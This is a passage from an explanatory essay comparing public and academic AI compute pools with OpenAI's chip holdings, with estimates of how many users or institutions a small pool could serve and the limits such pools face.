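A pool that decides quickly still has only the machines it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The figures for the three European machines come from State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), and the NAIRR figure comes from CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*.

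| Pool or company | AI chips | How many times more OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, initial resources | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | 350 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 320 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 160 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 74 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | About 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 1 |

The comparison counts only peak speed and treats each chip in the European machines as one H100 because the chips are from the same generation. These simplifications don't matter much, because the three European machines have about 40,000 chips combined and even the low end of the range for OpenAI is 31 times that. The University of Texas at Austin has more than 5,000 GPUs, which the university's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* describes as the most AI computing power in academia.

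The gap has probably widened since. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI, whose computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, told investors in April that it expected to pass ten gigawatts within a year. Its competitors spend on a similar scale. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $62 million a day, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At that rate, half an hour of spending would cover the cost of keeping 64 A100s in reserve for a year.

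Helping a few institutions takes very little of this capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has around a billion users and used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for them. That is about one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. At the same rate, the 64 chips for Kimi K3 could serve about 73,000 people. The real number would be lower, because most of OpenAI's users ask only a few questions and a reporter with a hundred thousand documents asks many more. The chips should still be plenty for a newsroom, a court or a parliament.

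Larger groups may be affordable to serve too. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego Supercomputer Center, told Government Technology that he could provide AI services to a million students for no more than $10 each a year. The total, at most $10 million, would rent about 475 A100s year-round if none of it went on staff. A consortium of universities could plausibly provide such a service for its own students, or for a city's schools and public offices if a supplier cut them off.

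No existing pool could replace a commercial service for a large country or train a model that competes with the newest commercial models. Epoch AI calculates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023. JUPITER could probably manage one such run if all its other users stopped.

A pool would also struggle to defend anybody against an attacker with the newest AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026. The pool could help a newspaper work out how somebody broke into its systems, but more machines would not necessarily stop the next attack if the attacker had a better model.
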